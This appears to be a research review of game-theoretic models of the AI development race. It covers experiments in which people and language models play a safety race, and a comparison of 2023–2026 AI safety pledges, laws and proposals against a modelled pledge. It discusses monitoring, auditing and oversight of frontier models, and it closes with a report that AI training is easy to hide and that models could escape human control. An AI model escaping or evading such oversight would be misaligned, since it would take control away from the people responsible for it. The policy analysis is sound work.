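| Laufer and colleagues | No disaster in the model | The developer's safety work, before the specialist acts | A regulator's floor |
| Gan | Both countries | A secret advance, if paid monitors find it in time | The other country restarts its programme |

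Over-regulation also depends on whether a model assumes that racers gain by getting the technology sooner. They do in the evolutionary race and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and both contain a range of low risks in which enforced safety leaves the racers worse off. In Roussel and colleagues' model, finishing sooner has no value except that it beats the rival. Two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest expect 0.5 each if both pause and $0.425 - 0.15C$ each if both race, so a mutual pause is better for them at every value of $C$. Gan assumes that both countries prefer a mutual pause. Neither model can therefore test whether a compulsory pause would be excessive. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule can be too strict for the companies because safety work becomes increasingly expensive. With equal contributions and an equal split, their earnings peak at a final safety level of 1 and fall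 to zero at 2.

If a disaster would hit everyone, punishing a breach can also endanger the punisher. A signer that punishes in the evolutionary model loses only speed, but one that punishes by returning to the race exposes itself to the disaster it was trying to prevent. Gan tests this by replacing the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing safer, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

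An outside institution that could penalise a cheater without restarting the race would avoid this problem. The evolutionary model includes such an institution, but one that never misjudges a developer and costs nothing to run. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* proposes studying regulators, companies and users as players who respond to one another, and suggests using such models to test standards, audits and the sharing of windfall profits.

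## Experiments on racing, pledging and punishing

Experiments can test what models of races, pledges and penalties assume about how people respond to risk, rivals and punishment. In one experiment, people played a race with the same payoffs per round as Han's group used, and in a later study, language models played the same race. Neither study included a pledge or a penalty, so the evidence on pledges and penalties comes from other games.

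### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them to play as rival companies. In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE, and UNSAFE had the usual speed advantage of 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Participants could see both players' previous choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

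Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds the winner had played UNSAFE, as in the evolutionary model, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and each pair ran one race.

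Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

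The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after behaviour in the first two groups had differed from the model's predictions. Its members chose UNSAFE 64.0 per cent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison of participants' averages, but that comparison treats the two players in a pair as independent when each was reacting to the other. The groups also differed in make-up, with South Africans forming 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. In a regression that allows for both problems, the effect of risk is not distinguishable from zero.

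The better-known findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. They used a logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means UNSAFE becomes more likely. The table gives the coefficients from the fullest version of the regression.

| Predictor of playing UNSAFE | Coefficient | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played UNSAFE in the previous round | 0.607 | $p = 0.002$ |
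| Each step of lead, after both played SAFE | −0.296 | $p = 0.048$ |
| Change in the effect of a lead if the player's own last move was UNSAFE | +0.466 | $p = 0.011$ |
| Player chose UNSAFE in the first round | 0.217 | $p < 0.1$ |
| Player's own previous move was UNSAFE | −0.193 | Not significant |
| Maximum risk of 60 per cent instead of 10 | −0.132 | Not significant |
| Maximum risk of 90 per cent instead of 10 | −0.191 | Not significant |

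The rival's last move had the clearest association with whether a player chose UNSAFE. The coefficient of 0.607 means that a player who would otherwise have chosen UNSAFE half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after the rival played UNSAFE.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose SAFE, each step a player was behind raised the odds of UNSAFE by about a third. But if the player's own last move was UNSAFE, the coefficients add up to a small opposite effect, with leaders slightly more likely to play UNSAFE again. One reason may be that players get ahead by playing UNSAFE, so leaders include many people who were inclined to choose it anyway.

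The rules may also explain the effect of falling behind. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could play UNSAFE for the higher round income without risking one. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, an unsafe developer can lose its income even if it loses the race.

The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In this regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, just short of significance ($p = 0.057$), and the strongest predictor is the player's own last move. Its coefficient is −0.620, so people who had just played UNSAFE were less likely to do it again. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between cautious and reckless pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients describe associations,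 because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

### What the results mean for the three zones

The zones of the evolutionary model are based on the assumption that payoffs determine which behaviour spreads. In this experiment the payoff boundary is 13 per cent and, if the only strategies are always-safe and always-unsafe, the imitation boundary is 66 per cent. The 10 per cent group is therefore in the innovation zone, the 60 per cent group in the dilemma zone and the 90 per cent group in the compliance zone. The model predicts unsafe play in the first two groups and safe play in the third, but people behaved almost identically at 60 and 90 per cent.

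This does not refute the model, because each participant ran a single race and never saw how other pairs had done, so they could not imitate them. The experiment does show that people who are told the risk do not work out the safer course on their first attempt, which is when a company facing a new technology would have to decide.

Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted their four-strategy version of the model, which includes both kinds of copier, to the participants' choices. When imitation strongly favours higher earnings, this version predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at a risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time at a risk of 60 per cent and 2 per cent of the time at a risk of 90 per cent. With the weak selection and frequent mutation that fit the choices best, it reproduces the general pattern, with somewhat more unsafe play at a risk of 10 per cent and little difference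 between the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

It achieves this by giving payoffs little influence. At the fitted intensity of selection, 0.01, a player who sees someone else earning 50 units more copies that person 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if earnings made no difference. The fit is also a weak test, because it only has to match three typical frequencies, one for each level of risk.

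Both results matter for the pledge, which suits the level of risk in the model only because developers copy whoever earns more. If real decision-makers respond to risk as weakly as these participants did, they may refuse a pledge they need or sign one they don't. But the pledge requires a developer to be safe only if its rival is, which suits people who react to what their rivals do.

### Language models in the race

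Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Several of the seven are small, cheap models, not their makers' strongest.

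The table compares responses to risk for people, the evolutionary model with strong selection, and the five models with published figures at each risk level. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Share of UNSAFE choices, per cent | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
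| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive, choosing UNSAFE in practically every decision at low risk and practically none at high risk. Its overall UNSAFE rate of 33 per cent suggests that it also played SAFE at a risk of 60 per cent. If so, it made the choices that maximise a pair's joint earnings.

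People also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven typical patterns. People's races fell into all eleven, Claude Opus 5's into only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's into three. People and models can therefore behave very differently even when their averages are similar. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, predicted almost nothing about the model's.

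Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by language models by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk had practically no connection with their choices. A language model's behaviour in this race is therefore better evidence of how it was instructed than of how a company would act.

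It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison.

For races with three, four and five companies, Pham and colleagues used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. The evolutionary model predicts that safety spreads less easily with more racers, but neither language model showed a steady trend. This is a weak test of the prediction because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt,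 and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano again played less safely when behind, choosing UNSAFE 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading. With the boldest descriptions, it chose UNSAFE 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues attribute this reversal to unsafe players being more likely to be in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

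### Pledges and deposits in other dilemmas

Most experiments on promises and penalties use public goods games. Cooperation always benefits the group in these games, so researchers can use them to test whether a pledge increases cooperation, but not whether it avoids over-regulation.

*The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma* (Chen and Komorita, 1994) reports two experiments in which some groups could make a pledge before deciding what to contribute and others could not. Pledging increased cooperation, but the size of the effect depended on how much commitment the pledge required. Chen and Komorita interpret this to mean that a pledge lets people coordinate their expectations only if it binds them to some degree. Similarly, the race model predicts that most teams will sign and cheat if there is no penalty.

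Losing a deposit can serve as the penalty when there is no strong institution to impose one. In Cherry and McEvoy (2013), *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, each player decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough players joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied with the agreement got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid deposits got them back and everyone played the ordinary game.

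Deposits brought groups close to the best possible result when the agreement required everybody to join. They were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when it could take effect with only some members. This supports the rule in the race model that a pledge stands only if all parties sign. As with compulsory insurance, members pay before any breach, but somebody still has to detect the breach and withhold the refund.

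Paying for enforcement can undo some of the benefit. In experiments reported by McEvoy (2008), coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. Contributions to the public good fell, partly because an agreement then needed more members to be worthwhile and partly because many members cheated. Contributions rose significantly when the agreement required everyone to join.

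### Choosing whether to have a sanctioning institution

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people will accept a body that can punish them. Players stayed in the same groups of four for 20 rounds and each received 20 points per round. In each round, players first chose whether to take part in an organisation whose members would have to contribute all 20 points to a shared pool. The organisation formed only if everyone who had volunteered then agreed. Those who stayed out could keep their points and still share in the pool.

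In one version, every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each of the four players. If all four joined, each earned 31.5 points after sharing the organisation's running cost of 2 points. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the members earned about 23.3 each and the outsider 44. The three members still earned more than the 20 points each player would have earned if nobody contributed, so players who cared only about their own earnings should have accepted the arrangement.

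Volunteers usually refused to form an organisation when some players stayed out. Groups formed one 43 per cent of the time in this version of the game and 61 per cent of the time in a second version with a return of 0.65. About three-quarters of these organisations included everyone. According to the working paper (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006), when all four players were willing, they went ahead 69 per cent of the time with the lower return and 91 per cent with the higher one. When one or two stayed out, the rates were below 23 and 38 per cent respectively.

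Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that people care about fairness and reject arrangements that let others free-ride, even at a cost to themselves. A partial pledge in an AI race would face stronger resistance, since an outsider can take the whole prize. Their result also suggests that a pledge requiring every signature may be easier to start than the race model implies, because willingness to join rises sharply when everyone takes part.

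People are more willing to accept punishment when they can leave free-riders behind. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people, in groups of 12, choose between two communities with separate common pools in each of 30 rounds. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The other had no rewards or punishments. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen the community with sanctions. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, against 3.2 in the other, and earned 51.4 tokens against 41.9.

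Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions by the end, compared with 83 per cent in Warsaw. Its members did not earn significantly more in either city.

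In these experiments, people who avoided sanctions also lost access to the contributions of those who accepted them, but a company that declines a safety pledge stays in the race. The result supports voluntary sanctions where members can exclude outsiders from something valuable, such as shared research or a market open only to signatories.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared a penalty on every unsafe player with a voluntary pledge in the same race. Such an experiment would assign each pair of players to a race with no rule, a race in which every unsafe player loses speed, or a race in which only signers who break their pledge lose speed. It would have to run all three at both a low and a higher risk, because the models predict that the pledge has an advantage over a strong penalty that is easy to impose only where unsafe play gives the racers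 a higher payoff.

That advantage would be hard to detect in the existing race. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two always-unsafe players expect 61.2 units each and two always-safe ones expect 59. Forcing everybody to be safe would cost each player 2.2 units, or about 4 pence. Even with no risk, the loss would be only 9 units. The experiment would need a larger reward for speed, for example by letting a pair that finished early start another race, as is assumed in the evolutionary model's payoffs.

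Players would also need to run several races and see how others had done, since the pledge in the model works through copying. Fernández Domingos and Han would like to see commitment, monitoring and liability tested, among other extensions.

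## How existing pledges and laws compare with the modelled pledge

Six features make the pledge work in Han and colleagues' race model. Joining is voluntary, membership is public, and developers who decline face no penalty. A signer has to play SAFE only if its rivals have also signed. Breaches are detected, and the penalty is larger than what the cheater gained. Companies and governments have drawn up many AI safety pledges since 2023, and laws in Europe and California now back some of them, but none has all six features. The early pledges were voluntary and public and did not penalize non-signers, but nobody had the power to punish a breach.

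### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models with outside experts before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. Nine more companies had joined by the end of July 2024. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and a company's duties did not depend on whether its rivals had joined.

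Sixteen companies made a stronger commitment at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more followed. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define a level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This resembles a promise to play SAFE, except that each company chooses its own level.

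In August 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 White House signatories on their commitments, using the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may only have kept its security measures private. But rivals can't tell such a company from one that broke its commitment either, and the modelled pledge relies on signers noticing a breach.

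The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written at the Paris summit, Wildeford lists new or updated frameworks from companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an Emirati firm. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the pledge gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

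Companies can also abandon their pledges. After employee protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed the promise in 2025, citing competition. Wildeford points out that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time and may face no consequences unless governments and the public keep watch.

In the race model, nearly every team signs a pledge that carries no penalty and then breaks it. Real companies did better, perhaps because they care about their reputations or because they signed up mainly to things they were willing to do anyway. The available scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

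### Company policies that depend on rivals

Several companies have added clauses to their safety policies that let them do less if their competitors do less. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework makes its adoption of some protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a comparable clause, and the February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

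These clauses partly resemble the modelled pledge, whose signers skip precautions when a rival declines to sign. But OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has already done, so OpenAI is more like the conditionally safe developer, whose copying comes too late in a short race. The clause also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when others are careless without requiring it to tighten them when others are careful.

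In June 2026, Anthropic moved closer to the all-or-nothing rule in the model. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reports that the company wanted a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down, which would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A pledge in the model has the same weakness when it requires every signature, because one refusal releases everybody.

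By November, Anthropic was taking some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that it had delayed training its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the 14 days, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety research.

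The one outside check on the delay is that Anthropic also disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But securities law punishes companies for lying about a precaution, not for failing to take one.

Restraint has so far hurt Anthropic less than the race model would predict. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead over competitors. In the race model, a safe developer who falls behind wins nothing. Yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as winning the race.

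Amodei's own explanation is that caution attracts staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. The race model does not include this reward. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company, but if the effect is large, some precautions would spread without any pledge.

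### Laws that back a promise

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and it requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

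A company that declines the code keeps the same duties but proves its compliance in a different way. A rival's refusal to sign doesn't release a signatory from its duties either. In the race model, by contrast, a developer who declines the pledge can skip precautions freely.

Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that ignores the request.

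California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, comes closer to punishing broken promises. Its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

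As in the model, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own promise. But every large developer must make a promise, and each writes its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 while keeping its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and concludes that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it has to. A separate document may just be easier for a regulator to use. Even so, penalising broken promises gives a company a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces. This can't happen in the race model, where SAFE means the same thing for every signer.

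### The White House accord and the proposals of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control over the most capable models, known as frontier models. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems.

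President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

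The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments because someone other than the company could notice a breach. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could pass their audits while taking very different precautions. Signers and non-signers are at least easy to identify. In early August, after the White House met the leading AI companies to discuss rules for frontier models, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A developer can't match its behaviour to a rival's obligations without knowing them.

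Amodei had proposed a more demanding scheme earlier in September, before the accord. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
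3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The evaluators directly address the problem of detecting breaches. When the model is extended so that signers sometimes miss a breach, honest signing at a disaster risk of 0.6 requires about a 31 per cent chance of noticing one. Staff inside the company could plausibly reach that for most kinds of breach.

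Evaluators have so far had only partial access. thezvi reports that the companies are withholding some things, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot examine.

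The second and third steps have made less progress. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not limit what either country builds.

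In November, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. The law he outlines would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, report serious incidents, submit to testing by the government or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

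This outline has no sponsor. Tech Trenches compares it with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that became public in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have made AI rules a priority. Stanton quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the White House to veto anything they pass and another who thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

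OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

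The proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcer, so it does not yet bind anyone. Its reasoning is close to the model's, though. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. It also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in training its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". In the model's terms, a developer in that position plays SAFE without knowing whether its rival has signed the pledge.

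Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike a pledge, it would apply to every developer in the country, regardless of what the developer had promised or what its rivals were doing, so it is an unconditional rule in the model's sense.

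The table applies the six checks to all of these arrangements.

| | Joining is voluntary | Membership is public | Duty depends on rivals joining | Somebody detects breaches | A breach costs more than cheating gains | Non-signers are left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough | Yes |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly left to the companies | No penalty | Yes |
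| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Only if a company publishes enough | No penalty | Yes |
| Company safety policies | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, in part | Mostly left to the company | No direct penalty | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through the Commission | Possibly, if the Commission gets a model withdrawn | No, the AI Act binds them |
| SB 53 | No, for large developers | Not applicable | No | Partly, through incident reports and employees | Unlikely for a large prize | Not applicable |
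| White House accord, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through outside auditors | No penalty in law | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | No | Not applicable | No | Probably, through testing and evaluators | Possibly, through a block | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Not applicable | No | Depends on enforcement | Depends on enforcement | Not applicable |

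The third column has the fewest matches. Only some company policies make a duty depend on what rivals do, and they do so by letting the company relax its own rules. No public agreement so far both takes effect once every leading developer has signed and punishes those who break it.

### Fines, delays and blocked releases

Fines work poorly in the race model because the prize is so large. In the running example, at a disaster risk of 0.6, a fine must reach about 13 per cent of the prize before safe play spreads more easily. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be large enough only if the prize were below about $8 million.

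AI companies are competing for much more. Anthropic's fundraising round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, according to CNA. That value reflects everything investors expect the company to earn, so it overstates the prize in any single race. But if winning one race were worth only a hundredth of that sum, the fine would have to be about $1.25 billion, or 1,250 violations at California's maximum. Under the AI Act, a company with yearly sales of $50 billion would face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which would be just enough for that prize but far too little for one ten times as large. A company that thought it might escape detection would also give the fine less weight.

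A delay reduces the unsafe developer's speed, which decides the race in the model. An unsafe developer with a speed advantage of 1.5 finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe one needs. To cancel that lead, a regulator would have to delay the unsafe developer by more than a third of the time that safe development takes. For a project that takes 18 months to develop safely, that is more than six months. A six-week delay would be enough only for projects that take less than 18 weeks to develop safely. If cutting corners made development only 10 per cent faster, six weeks would be enough for projects that take less than 66 weeks.

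A regulator that blocked a model until its developer had done the missing safety work would not need to know the speed advantage, because the block would last as long as the work took. The developer would lose the time it had saved. It could still gain by using the blocked model internally to build the next one, which is a reason to cover internal use as well as public release, as Amodei's outline does.

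The proposed waiting period would apply to every frontier company, including those that have broken no rule, so in the model it would be part of the cost of playing SAFE. A company that waits alone, as Anthropic is doing for 14 days, bears that cost while its rivals do not.

Forecasters expect the waiting period to slow progress modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly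 behind. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Amodei had hoped that a slower pace might gain a year or two.

Holding up a training run has even less effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. This is probably a slight underestimate. The effect of a delay depends less on its length than on how much of the developer's work it stops, so a regulator who punished a cheater by postponing its next training run for six weeks might take away only a few days of progress.

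A strong penalty on speed also risks over-regulation again if it applies to every unsafe developer. Amodei's outline tries to avoid this by letting the regulator block only models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The regulator then has to judge how high the risk is, a judgement the modelled pledge was meant to make unnecessary. Lifland thinks contested judgements are hard to avoid given the current state of risk assessment, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

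### The case for binding everyone

Amodei argues that the public would be at risk even if only one company abandoned safe practices. The modelled pledge offers no protection against such a company, which can decline to sign and take whatever risks it likes. The signers are then free to do the same. Releasing the signers in this way is a strength in the model only when the danger falls on the developers alone, because they ignore harm to outsiders when deciding whether to sign.

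The developers would also write the rules. In the model, a pledge spreads when signing benefits the signers, and companies that draft their own commitments can choose ones that demand little of them. Karpf accepts that commercial competition produces a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when led by a company that was preparing to go public.

Others worry that binding rules would have harmful side effects. Wildeford warns that rules written before anybody understands a technology can block useful products such as driverless cars, which are probably already safer than human drivers but face very high standards. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests and a 60-day wait, while a laboratory trying to catch up would face the same requirements with a fraction of the money. Amodei's outline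 limits this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier, but it would still make the frontier harder to reach.

Voluntary pledges may also lead to binding rules. Wildeford describes how airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before governments made them law. A pledge can also affect companies that never signed it, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers test their models for a particular danger, one that skipped the test could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Unlike a fine for breaking a pledge, liability compensates outsiders for their losses, but only after the harm and only as far as the company can pay. Amodei wants any federal law to leave this liability intact.

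No national law binds everyone in an international race. An American statute would leave Chinese developers as non-signers, free to race ahead while American companies wait. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China to give the United States time to slow down. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, and therefore wants an international agreement. Anthropic acknowledged in June that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic* reports that the company compared the problem with nuclear arms control and said AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.
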